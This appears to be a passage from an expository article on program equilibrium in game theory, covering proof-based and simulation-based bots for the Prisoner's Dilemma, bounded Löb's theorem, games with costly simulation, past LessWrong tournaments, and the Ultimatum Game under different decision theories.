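| | FairBot | PrudentBot | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

PrudentBot needs the stronger system to prove that FairBot defects against "always defect". FairBot does so because PA contains no proof that "always defect" cooperates. PA can easily prove that "always defect" defects. Showing that PA has no proof of the opposite also requires assuming that PA doesn't prove contradictory statements. PA can't prove this about itself, but PA+1 has it as an axiom. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would never find the second proof for FairBot or for its own copy, and would defect against both.

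Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this general type needs some such test against a third program in order to both cooperate with FairBot and defect against "always cooperate". Roughly, this is because a program that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot can prove that FairBot cooperates with it, and it can prove the same about "always cooperate", so it can't tell the two apart by considering only how they behave towards it.

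PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against every opponent in the table, but it does worse against some others. Suppose Column submits a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent would cooperate with "always cooperate". FairBot would do so, so Column's program cooperates with FairBot, FairBot can prove this, and both players get 2. Column's program defects against PrudentBot, which would defect against "always cooperate", and both players get 1. Barasz and colleagues describe several obstacles to defining a best program. One reason to expect such obstacles is that opponents can reward or punish particular ways of deciding.

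### Computing the outcome of a match

FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent acts towards it and towards simpler programs. An algorithm can find the outcome of any match between two modal agents, even though neither agent can search through infinitely many proofs. Two members of the group implemented this algorithm and used it to check their results.

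The method evaluates statements at a series of levels, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, □φ counts as true if φ is true at every lower level. No level is below 0, so every statement counts as provable there. Level 0 represents the possibility, which PA can't exclude, that PA is inconsistent and proves everything. Level 1 represents the possibility that PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and so on. PA proves one of these statements exactly when it is true at every level. After a certain level the truth values stop changing, and the final values show what the agents actually do.

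For PrudentBot against FairBot, the rules are as follows.

- d, "FairBot cooperates with 'always defect'", is true if PA proves a false statement.
- f, "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot", is true if PA proves p.
- p, "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot", is true if PA proves f and PA+1 proves that d is false. The second part is the same as PA proving "if PA is consistent, then d is false".

The last two columns show what would happen if PrudentBot used PA for both conditions.

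| Level | d | p | f | p, using PA only | f, using PA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | true | false | true |
| 2 and above | false | true | true | false | false |

At level 0 everything is provable, so all the statements are true. At level 1, PA no longer proves a false statement, so d becomes false. The statement "if PA is consistent, then d is false" is true at level 0, where PA is inconsistent, and at every higher level, where d is false. It is therefore provable at every level, so p and f stay true and both programs cooperate.

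If PrudentBot used only PA, it would have to prove that d is false without assuming consistency. Because d is true at level 0, "d is false" no longer counts as provable from level 1 onwards, and p becomes false. From level 2 onwards f is also false, and both programs defect.

### Proofs of limited length

Bounded FairBot limits its search to proofs of at most k symbols, so it always halts. Critch and colleagues call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It is never exploited, but it defects against an opponent whose cooperation takes more than k symbols to prove.

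When k is small, the program defects even against its own copy, because no proof that would make it cooperate fits within the limit. The ordinary version of Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists but not that it is short, so Critch developed a version for proofs of limited length. Here □ₖφ means "φ has a proof of at most k symbols", and φ[k] is a statement that mentions the number k.

**Bounded Löb's theorem.** Suppose the proof system proves, for all k above some number, that □ₖφ[k] → φ[k]. Then for every sufficiently large k, φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols.

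Let φ[k] be the statement "bounded FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". If φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies find it and cooperate, so the condition holds. Therefore, for large enough k, the copies do find a proof and cooperate.

The proof fits within the limit because most of it is the same for every k. The other steps mention k, but writing down a number takes very few symbols compared with its size. A limit of one billion, for example, has only ten digits. As k grows, the limit therefore grows much faster than the length of the proof.

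### Programs that behave unexpectedly

Critch and colleagues use such programs to show that intuition is a poor guide to the outcomes of these matches. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") is bounded FairBot with cooperation and defection swapped.

```
CupodBot(opponent), with limit k:
    if there is a proof of at most k symbols that
       "opponent defects against CupodBot":
        defect
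    else:
        cooperate
```

CupodBot cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect, so it never exploits anyone. Yet for large k, two CupodBots defect against each other. If there is a short enough proof that they defect, they find it and defect, so bounded Löb's theorem applies again, this time with "defects" in place of "cooperates". They get 1 each, while two bounded FairBots get 2 each, even though FairBots defect by default.

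Another of their programs, CIMCIC, cooperates if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. It is never exploited either, because if it cooperates, the statement it proved is true, and so the opponent cooperates too. Against an exact copy, it has to prove a statement of the form "if X, then X", so the proof does not need Löb's theorem.

DIMCID is a program that defects if it finds a proof that its cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Critch and colleagues gave the example of DIMCID cooperating with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this is wrong and that, for large enough k, DIMCID defects against every opponent. The statement DIMCID tries to prove is equivalent to "DIMCID defects or its opponent does". A short proof that DIMCID defects would establish this statement and so make DIMCID defect. By bounded Löb's theorem,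 such a proof exists whatever the opponent does.

Critch and colleagues conclude from such cases that it makes little sense to model the designers of these programs as being in equilibrium with each other if they can't foresee the outcome of a single match. They therefore want theorists to study the matches for their own sake before asking which programs a designer would choose.

### The gap in the bounded theorem

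Critch first posted the bounded theorem in 2016 and published it in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. In 2026, Levine asked an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check a list of open problems, and the model found a gap in the published proof and proposed a repair. On 28 July 2026, Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis, the condition under which it applies.

Levine reported in September 2026 that the corrected theorem requires a condition called internal domination, which nobody had yet established for a specific proof system and way of coding statements as numbers. Levine lists an open problem with two parts: to establish the condition for such a case, and to use the "repaired cooperation argument", the corrected argument that two bounded FairBots cooperate, to calculate an explicit limit above which they cooperate.

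Levine also asks, more generally, how long the shortest proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem can be if the hypothesis has a proof of k symbols. With an explicit numerical answer, a designer would know how much searching to allow, not just that some amount is enough. As a first step, Levine suggests running the search in a weak proof system for two particular programs and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

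Theorists have since shown that a sufficient limit exists for particular proof systems. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a 2026 workshop paper, used the proof checker Lean to verify outcomes for nine programs. Levine notes that it included a version of Critch's theorem in a specially designed proof system. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proved a bounded version for a system based on ordinary PA and used it to show that two bounded FairBots cooperate for all sufficiently large k. Their proof doesn't establish how large k must be.

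Critch's theorem relied on several assumptions about efficiency. One was that if a statement has a proof, the system can verify that proof with a second proof whose length is at most proportional to the first's. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their system, in which the second proof's length may grow as fast as the sixteenth power of the first's. This is still enough, because the argument verifies only proofs far shorter than k.

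### FairBot against its mirror image

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when bounded FairBot meets CupodBot with the same limit. Bounded FairBot cooperates if it proves that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot defects if it proves that bounded FairBot defects. Neither rule directly settles the outcome. Duclaux and colleagues solve the problem with a symmetry argument that requires specifying the proof system exactly.

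Their system, S, is PA with two extra symbols, one for cooperating and one for defecting. An axiom states that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Because the axioms treat the two actions alike, swapping the action symbols throughout a proof produces another valid proof of the same length. (The programs' names inside the proofs must change accordingly, so Duclaux and colleagues construct names for which this works.)

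So swapping the actions in both programs' code makes each program do the opposite of what it did before. This is true whatever the payoffs are, because the programs never refer to them.

1. Let bounded FairBot play a against CupodBot, and let CupodBot play b.
2. Swap the actions in both programs. Bounded FairBot becomes CupodBot, and CupodBot becomes bounded FairBot.
3. The program that is now CupodBot must play the opposite of a. But it is still playing against bounded FairBot, so it must also play b.
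4. So b is the opposite of a, and exactly one of the two programs cooperates.
5. Bounded FairBot never cooperates with a defector. So it defects, and CupodBot cooperates.

Bounded FairBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0, so CupodBot can be exploited even by a program designed to reciprocate. This holds for every limit k, even when k is too small for either program to prove anything and both take their default actions. By contrast, the results that depend on Löb's theorem hold only when k is above some unknown threshold.

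### Matches that depend on an open question

Duclaux and colleagues examine twelve programs, some of which simulate their opponents. The programs form 78 pairs, including each program paired with a copy of itself, and the researchers determine the outcome for 69 of them. In each of the other nine, a program searches for a proof of a statement that is true only because another program's search fails.

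When a program searches every proof of up to k symbols without success, there may be no proof of at most k symbols that the search fails. For example, a program might search, with limit k, for a proof that it defects against its own copy, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proved statement would be false. That can't happen in a system that proves only true statements, so the search fails and the program defects. A short proof that the search fails could easily be extended to a proof that the program defects, but no proof that it defects fits within k symbols.

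One undecided match is between bounded FairBot and CupodTrollBot, which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent is literally CupodBot and otherwise cooperates. CupodTrollBot cooperates in this match because bounded FairBot is not CupodBot, so its search fails. Bounded FairBot will cooperate too if it can prove this, but it must prove within k symbols that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols fails. Both players get 2 if it finds such a proof; otherwise bounded FairBot defects and gets 3, and CupodTrollBot gets 0.

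Duclaux and colleagues connect such cases to a long-standing open question in logic. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n symbols leads to a contradiction. S proves Con(n) for any particular n, because one can in principle check all proofs of up to n symbols. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of a proof of Con(n) must grow at least as fast as some small positive power of n, but nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough. If bounded FairBot finds its proof against CupodTrollBot for all large k, then about n symbols are enough.

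PrudentBot uses PA+1 because of this same difficulty. The unbounded PrudentBot can use a stronger system to show that another program's search fails, but as Duclaux and colleagues point out, a bounded program can only raise its limit on proof length. They define a bounded PrudentBot that uses the same system and the same limit for both conditions. It defects against "always cooperate", as intended. Whether it cooperates with bounded FairBot, or even with its own copy, depends on the open question. Barasz and colleagues had expected their results to carry over to limited proofs with suitable settings, but Critch and colleagues were already unsure whether known results in logic were enough for all the modal agents.

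Duclaux and colleagues checked all their outcomes in Lean. For the undecided outcomes, they proved what follows from each possible answer. The formalization has about 159,000 lines, about 96,000 of them for the bound on verifying proofs that bounded Löb's theorem requires. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code over about two months. Since Lean checks every step, a reader needs to trust only Lean, the logic library and ten basic definitions. In their later study of which programs do well, Duclaux and colleagues repeat the analysis for both answers to the open question.

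### Practical limits

The programs described here look for proofs by checking every possible text in order. With 50 different symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of exactly 100 symbols, far more than any computer could check. The bounded programs always halt in principle, but Duclaux and colleagues call running them computationally impractical and instead work out the outcomes by reasoning about the programs. Critch and colleagues expect their results to apply also to practical verification software, which uses rules of thumb to find proofs faster. Designers could also submit a proof with their program, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

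Even an efficient search works only if there is a reasonably short proof of what the opponent will do. Such a proof is easy to find for a program whose only instruction is to cooperate. It is much harder to find for a large neural network, because the network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, even if the searching program can read them all. Duclaux and colleagues describe a large gap between their small programs and such networks, and hope that research into the networks' internal workings will help to close it.

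Bounded FairBot defects if it can't prove in time that the other program will cooperate, even if that program would have cooperated. Designers who want its cooperation therefore have a reason to write programs whose cooperation is easy to prove. This works only if the designer can choose a simple program that is also good enough for its other tasks.

A program could also estimate how likely its opponent is to cooperate, which Levine suggests for opponents whose behaviour is hard to prove. In a method called logical induction, a program gives each mathematical statement a price between 0 and 1, as if it were a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. The program revises these prices as it finds more proofs, so that no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits. Before it has a proof, the program can use the price of "my opponent cooperates"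 as the probability of cooperation. But a program that cooperates because this price is high, without a proof, can be exploited when the estimate is wrong.

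## Programs that simulate each other

A program can also predict its opponent by running it, even if the opponent is too complicated to prove anything about. The obvious program of this kind for the Prisoner's Dilemma is the following.

```
Copycat(opponent):
    run opponent, with Copycat as its opponent
    do whatever it does
```

In an interview on episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that Copycat would work if the designers submitted their programs in turn. A designer who sees that the other has submitted Copycat can choose only between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and so prefers to cooperate. But if both designers submit Copycat, the programs run each other endlessly and never choose an action.

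### Stopping the regress

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the regress by having the program sometimes cooperate without running anything.

```
ε-grounded FairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run opponent, with this program as its opponent
        do whatever it does
```

Suppose both players submit this program. Row's program starts a simulation with probability 1 − ε, the simulated program starts another with the same probability, and so on. The probability of at least n nested simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This approaches zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of nested simulations:

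(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + (1 − ε)³ + … = (1 − ε)/ε.

If ε is 0.05, there are 19 nested simulations on average, and the chance of 100 or more is about 0.6%. The last program in the chain cooperates outright, the program that ran it copies that action, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore always cooperate and get 2 each.

To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose Column submits a program that defects with probability d against ε-grounded FairBot. Row's program then defects with probability (1 − ε)d. Compared with mutual cooperation, Column gains 1 when his own program defects and loses 2 when Row's does, so his expected payoff is

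2 + d − 2(1 − ε)d = 2 − (1 − 2ε)d.

If ε is at most 1/2, this payoff is never more than 2, so Column has no reason to deviate. For example, always defecting (d = 1) gives him 1 + 2ε.

| ε | Average number of nested simulations | Payoff from always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.02 |

A smaller ε makes defecting less attractive, but the program takes longer to run. Filan objects that most of the simulations in a long chain are wasted. Oesterheld replies that a program could recognise this situation and draw the length of the chain at random instead of simulating every step, much as a compiler simplifies code before it runs.

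ε-grounded FairBot fully passes one of the three tests described earlier, since it treats programs that behave alike in the same way. It nearly passes the test of never being exploited. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates with probability ε, so its expected payoff is 1 − ε instead of 1. It doesn't always halt, because it runs forever if it simulates a program that never stops.

### Each simulation as a round of a repeated game

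Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Suppose Row's program runs Column's, which runs Row's again, and this last run cooperates without running another program. That run corresponds to the first round of a repeated game, the run of Column's program to the second, and Row's actual move to the third. Unlike in a repeated game, only the actual moves determine the payoffs.

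Since ε-grounded FairBot stops with probability ε at each level, the corresponding repeated game ends with probability ε after each round. If ε is 0.05, the game lasts 20 rounds on average. A player who always defects against tit for tat gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 22 over 20 rounds. That is 1.1 per round, the same as the payoff in the table.

This correspondence lets a designer turn other strategies for two-player repeated games into programs. The designer chooses an opening action, which the program takes with probability ε, and a rule for responding to the opponent's simulated action. In a game with several degrees of cooperation, the rule could be to cooperate slightly more than the opponent did. Oesterheld proves that these programs inherit properties of the original strategies, such as how much an opponent can exploit them.

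The rule can use only the opponent's latest action, so it excludes "win-stay, lose-switch", another well-known strategy, in which a player repeats her last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected. A program would also need to know its own previous move to follow that strategy.

### Opponents that always cooperate

Like FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Oesterheld told Filan that this may not be a mistake, because a designer might submit such a program as part of a larger plan.

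Suppose Column's designer writes a numbered list of programs. Program 0 always cooperates. Program 1 cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with program 0, program 2 cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with program 1, and so on. The designer submits one of them at random, and each program is 1 − ε times as likely as the one before it. If Row's program defects against program 0, she gains 1 when she meets program 0 but loses 2 when she meets program 1, which now defects. The same is true of defecting against any other program on the list. Row therefore can't gain by defecting if 2(1 − ε) is at least 1, which again means that ε is at most 1/2.

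Filan answers that people do submit badly designed programs, and that a good program should exploit them. Oesterheld agrees that exploiting them is the way to win a tournament, where few people would submit a program from such a list. The best response to an unconditional cooperator depends on how likely it is that somebody designed it to go with programs that check how others treat it.

A program could try to determine whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. But the program acts only once, so it can't experiment as a player in a repeated game can. It would have to work out the consequences of an action it may never take, which raises the problems with counterfactuals described earlier.

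### Why three players are harder

With three players, the natural extension is for each program to simulate both of the others with probability 1 − ε. Each program then starts 2(1 − ε) simulations on average. If ε is below 1/2, this is more than one, so the expected number of simulations grows with each level of nesting.

The probability h that a program halts satisfies

h = ε + (1 − ε)h²,

because it either cooperates outright or starts two simulations that must both halt. For ε below 1/2, the solution that describes these programs is h = ε/(1 − ε). With ε at 0.05, a program halts only about 5% of the time.

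In some games, each program needs to simulate only one other player. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives the example of a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff, including her own, and each defector adds 2 to her own. If each program copies one of the other two players, chosen at random, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3. It doesn't matter who defected first, because defecting in response lowers every other player's payoff.

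In other games, the punishment has to target a particular player. Suppose players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can punish one of them by taking 3 from that player and giving it to the other. If player 1's program simulates player 2 and player 2 defects, the simulation doesn't show whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3 for defecting in a deeper simulation. In the second case, punishing player 2 would reward player 3, who defected first.

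Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve both problems by letting all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program finds the first number below ε, and that number's position determines which round of the imaginary repeated game the program is in. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.08. The third number is the first one below 0.1, so every program is in round 3. To find out what happened in round 1, a program runs all the programs on the sequence starting from 0.08, which makes them choose their opening actions. For round 2, it runs them on the sequence starting from 0.35. It then responds to the actions from both rounds.

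Every simulated program is in an earlier round than the program that runs it, so the simulations must end. A program also can't behave well only when it is being simulated, because it can't tell when that is happening: a random sequence looks just as random with its first few numbers removed.

Without further changes, these programs would repeat the same simulations so often that their expected running time would be infinite for small ε, even though they halt with probability 1. Cooper and colleagues solve this by storing the results. With n players, there are only n different simulations for each earlier round, so the expected running time becomes finite.

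### Which payoffs simulation can sustain

Cooper and colleagues ask how many of the payoffs in Tennenholtz's folk theorem are available to programs that use their opponents' code only by running it.

| Programs | Payoffs they can sustain |
|---|---|
| Programs that compare texts (Tennenholtz) | Everything reachable by independent randomising that gives each player at least the minmax payoff |
| Simulating programs with shared random numbers | Everything reachable by independent or correlated randomising that gives each player more than the minmax payoff |
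| Simulating programs with separate random numbers | Everything reachable by independent randomising that gives each player more than the minmax payoff, if payoffs are additively separable; in other games, sometimes less |

Shared random numbers let the programs correlate their play, for example by tossing a coin to decide who fights and who gives way in the game described earlier. The theorem doesn't cover outcomes in which a player gets exactly the minmax payoff, such as the payoffs of 2.5 and 1 that CliqueBot-style programs can sustain in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

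With separate random numbers, each program determines its own round, so one may be in round 2 while another is in round 7. This does little harm if payoffs are additively separable, meaning each player's payoff is a sum of amounts that each depend on only one player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma has this property, since cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. So does the three-player game with targeted punishment. If player 2 defects there, he gains 5 but loses 3 when player 1 punishes him and another 3 when player 3 defects in response. The other players miss his defection with probability ε, so cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6.

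In other games, it matters whether the punishment comes at the same time as the defection. In another example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces to share. They get 10 each if they all cooperate. If one or two defect while the rest cooperate, the defectors get 14 each and the others get nothing. If at least two hire lawyers, all three get 9.

Since two pirates can hold the third to 9 by hiring lawyers, the folk theorem allows an equilibrium in which everyone cooperates. But suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, based on a random number that stays the same throughout any one opponent's simulations. Each of the other pirates sees her defect with probability 3/4, independently of each other and of what she actually does. If they hire lawyers when they see her defect, they both do so only 9/16 of the time, leaving her with 9. The rest of the time she gets 13 on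 average, so she averages 10.75. If they defect when they see her defect, she averages about 10.66. Either way, she does better than by cooperating.

With shared random numbers, the others' simulations would show her defecting exactly when she really does. Cooper and colleagues prove that with separate random numbers, no programs of this kind can sustain full cooperation among the pirates, as long as the programs don't punish others by refusing to halt. Simulation without shared randomness therefore can't achieve everything that comparing texts can. Exactly which payoffs it can sustain is still unknown.

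### When a simulating program meets a proving program

Designers who never talk to each other may choose different methods. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Oesterheld (2022) shows that their programs can still cooperate. If one designer submits ε-grounded FairBot and the other submits the proof-based FairBot, both programs cooperate.

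1. If there is a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates. This follows from FairBot's code.
2. If FairBot cooperates, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates too, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
3. So if there is a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof. FairBot therefore cooperates, and so does ε-grounded FairBot.

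ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with CIMCIC, the program that looks for a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. Line 2, with CIMCIC in place of FairBot, gives the proof that CIMCIC needs, so this case doesn't require Löb's theorem.

PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with ε-grounded FairBot. The original version cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against "always defect", but ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with that program with probability ε. PrudentBot would therefore defect and get 1 + 2ε, while ε-grounded FairBot would get 1 − ε. Oesterheld relaxes the test to require only that the opponent defect with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε.

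Any two of these four programs cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium, while CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. The note mostly sets aside limits on proof length, which matter especially for PrudentBot.

### When only one player can simulate

Sometimes only one player needs to check the other. In a trust game from *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Ann has $3, which she can keep or send to Bob. If she sends it, the money doubles to $6. Bob can then be greedy and keep it all, or be fair and return $4.

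| | Bob is greedy | Bob is fair |
|---|---|---|
| Ann keeps the money | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Ann sends the money | 0, 6 | 4, 2 |

Without simulation, Ann keeps the money, because Bob would be greedy if she sent it. Suppose instead that Bob submits a program that Ann's program can run before deciding. One run isn't enough if Bob's program can randomise afresh each time. If it is greedy with probability q, it looks fair in the test with probability 1 − q, and Bob's expected payoff is (1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars. This reaches $2.25 when q is 1/4, so he does better by being greedy occasionally than by always being fair.

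Suppose Bob's program cheats with probability q, and Ann's program runs it twice and sends the money only if both runs are fair. Bob then expects (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is at most $2. He can't gain by cheating, so trust is an equilibrium. The general-purpose simulating programs with separate random numbers can't sustain this outcome, because they let Bob cheat in a way that Ann detects no more often than he cheats. In this example, Ann's program can safely run Bob's any number of times because Bob's doesn't simulate anything.

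#### Paying to simulate

This equilibrium breaks down if simulating costs money. If Bob is always fair, Ann has no reason to pay to simulate him. But if she never does, Bob has no reason to be fair. In 2023, Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied games in which only one player can simulate the other and has to pay to do so.

Suppose Ann can pay c dollars to see what Bob's program will do, including the results of its random choices. She then sends the money only if the program will be fair. There is an equilibrium in which both players randomise.

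- Ann simulates with probability 2/3 and otherwise sends the money without checking. If Bob is fair, he gets $2. If he is greedy, he gets $6 with probability 1/3, which is also worth $2, so he is willing to randomise.
- Bob is fair with probability 1 − c/3. Ann then expects 4 − 4c/3 dollars whether she simulates or simply sends the money.

Ann prefers this to keeping her $3 if c is less than 75 cents. If c is 30 cents, for example, Bob is fair 90% of the time, Ann expects $3.60 and Bob expects $2. Both do better than they would without simulation. But keeping the money is still an equilibrium, because if Ann expects Bob always to be greedy, she has no reason to pay for a simulation.

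#### When Bob's choices are unpredictable

The result changes if Ann can learn only the probability that Bob will be fair, because he uses randomness that she can't predict. She is willing to send the money if this probability is at least 3/4, because sending is then worth at least $3 to her on average. Bob has no reason to make it higher, so if he expects Ann to check, he sets it at 3/4 and gets $3 on average when she sends the money.

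At that probability, though, Ann gets only $3 on average by sending the money, the same as by keeping it. Paying for the simulation would leave her with less than $3, so she won't do it at any positive price. Without the simulation, Bob is greedy, so Ann keeps her money.

#### When simulation harms both players

In Matching Pennies, simulation harms only the player whose program can be run. It harms both players if Column can also stay out of the game, which gives each of them 25 cents. Without simulation, Column plays, and each expects 50 cents. If Row can simulate Column's program, Column would lose by playing and so stays out.

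Now suppose Row can pay 5 cents to simulate Column and see which side he will choose. If Column always played, Row would always simulate and win, so Column would do better to stay out. But if Column always stayed out, Row would have no reason to pay. In equilibrium, Row simulates half the time and Column plays 10% of the time. On average, Column gets 25 cents and Row gets 27.5 cents, so both are worse off than if Row couldn't simulate.

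Randomness that the other player cannot predict destroys trust between Ann and Bob, but it prevents the harm in this game. Row would learn only that Column chooses heads half the time, which is useless to her, so Column could safely play.

#### Simulating the whole interaction

In a 2024 paper, the same three researchers gave all the players a joint simulation device, which shows them a simulation of their own interaction. With probability 1 − ε, the simulated players also have such a device, and the same holds at each deeper level of simulation. According to Cooper and colleagues, this is enough for a full folk theorem, and their own programs, which use shared random numbers, achieve roughly the same result without a central device.

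### Tournaments between programs

In 2013, Alex Mennen organised a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for members of the online forum LessWrong. Each entrant submitted a program written in the language Scheme, and each program played one round against every other, with the opponent's source code as input. If a program failed to answer within ten seconds, its author got the payoff for cooperating and the opponent got the payoff for facing a defector, so that nobody would gain by making a program fail.

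Of the 21 entries, the top three scored 39, 38 and 36 points. All three ignored their opponents' code and chose at random, and the winner favoured defecting. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, takes this as a sign that attempts to analyse opponents failed badly.

Luck also affected the results. When a participant ran the tournament another hundred times, the three random programs came third, sixth and seventh on average. The program with the highest average waited nine seconds and then defected against almost every opponent, so any program that ran it more than once ran out of time. The second-place program simulated its opponents, but it had defected against all of them in the original tournament. The new ranking was therefore no better evidence than the original one that reading source code leads to cooperation.

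The entrants' comments suggest several reasons for the failure. Those who worked hardest had prepared for sophisticated opponents, but most of the opponents were simple. Three entries always cooperated, and some of the complicated programs failed to exploit them. A single run of a randomized program is weak evidence of what it will do next time. Some programs contained obvious faults. One entrant noticed that his program defected against its own copy and cooperated with a program that always defects, but he entered it anyway.

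In the discussion before the tournament, one participant described a program that would usually simulate its opponent and copy its move, but would occasionally cooperate without simulating, to end the regress. This was essentially ε-grounded FairBot, five years before Oesterheld's paper.

In a second tournament, in 2014, programs played 100 rounds against each opponent. They couldn't read an opponent's code, but they could run it from any history of moves they chose. A program could test what its opponent would do in the next round if the program defected now. Simulating later rounds also couldn't cause an infinite regress, because the game ended after round 100. After every program had played every other, the lower-scoring half dropped out, and the rest played again until there was a winner or a tie. The organiser repeated the whole tournament 1,000 times.

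Two of the eleven entries tied for first place. Both used simulation to check whether their opponents would punish a defection, and generally cooperated if so. In 963 of the 1,000 tournaments, these two and the third-place program, which used a similar method, reached the final together and cooperated throughout. Simulation worked better here than analysis had in 2013. But players who meet for 100 rounds can punish each other without access to code, so the result is weaker evidence about one-round games.

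Entrants in a tournament also have different aims from players in the base game. In 2014, one program defected near the end of a match, which lost it 2 points and its opponent 5. This is a bad move in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can be worthwhile in an elimination tournament. Filan took part in a later tournament in which people could submit up to three programs and bet on the winner. He realised afterwards that the best plan would have been to submit two programs that cooperated with his third and defected against everyone else's, and to bet on the third.

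## The Ultimatum Game between players who know each other's procedures

In the Ultimatum Game, what the players know about each other's programs mainly affects how they split the money. The Responder may end up with $1 or $9, depending on who can predict whom.

### When one player predicts the other

In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) works out what the Proposer offers under different pairings of decision theories. To avoid ties at $0 and $10, we assume that a player who would get nothing either way prefers no deal.

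If both players follow CDT, the Responder accepts $1 because accepting makes her $1 richer. The Proposer can predict this, so he offers $1.

Two EDT players reach the same result if the Responder decides after seeing the offer. Before she sees it, learning that she refuses low offers would be good news, because a Proposer who predicted this would offer more. Once she sees an offer of $1, refusing it is no longer evidence of a higher offer and would leave her with nothing, so she accepts.

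An LDT Proposer also offers $1 to a CDT or EDT Responder. He might look for a proof that some offer would get him $10, then for one that would get him $9. He stops searching when he finds that she will accept $1, which leaves him $9.

Suppose that a CDT or EDT Proposer can run the program of an updateless LDT Responder before he makes his offer. She knows this, and knows that he will make whichever offer leaves him with the most. She therefore compares policies by the offers they would lead to. He would offer $1 if her policy were to accept everything, but $9 if it were to reject anything lower, because his simulation would show that a lower offer gets him nothing. She adopts the second policy, and would follow it even if he offered $1.

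This result requires the Proposer's offer to depend on the Responder's policy. If he can't predict her and offers $3 out of habit, refusing gains her nothing, so she accepts. It also requires her to be updateless. If she followed basic functional decision theory and treated the offer as already settled, she would accept $1.

| Proposer | Responder | Who predicts whom | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT or EDT | CDT or EDT, deciding after the offer | The Proposer predicts the Responder | $1 |
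| LDT | CDT or EDT, deciding after the offer | The Proposer predicts the Responder | $1 |
| CDT or EDT | Updateless LDT | The Proposer predicts the Responder, who knows this | $9 |
| Updateless LDT | Updateless LDT | Each predicts the other | No agreed answer |

A CDT Responder could also get almost everything if she could bind herself in advance. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* gives the example, in a $100 game, of a Responder who promises to pay a friend $10,000 if she accepts less than $99.99. Accepting a lower offer would then cost her far more than she gained, so a Proposer who knows about the promise has to offer $99.99.

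### Every division is a program equilibrium

Designers in a program game can bind themselves without a friend's help, because they make no further decisions after submitting their programs. Suppose both submit the following program, with s set to any whole number of dollars from 0 to 10.

```
if the other player's code ≠ my code:
    as Proposer: offer $0
    as Responder: reject every offer
else:
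    as Proposer: offer $s
    as Responder: accept $s
```

The Responder gets $s and the Proposer gets the rest. A designer who submits a different program gets $0, whatever s is, because the opponent's program then offers nothing or rejects every offer. This is Tennenholtz's folk theorem applied to a game in which both minmax payoffs are zero.

In the ordinary game, subgame perfection rules out most of these divisions, because the Responder would have no reason to carry out her threats to reject low offers. A submitted program carries out its threat automatically, so access to code removes the usual argument for a $1 offer but doesn't provide an argument for any other offer.

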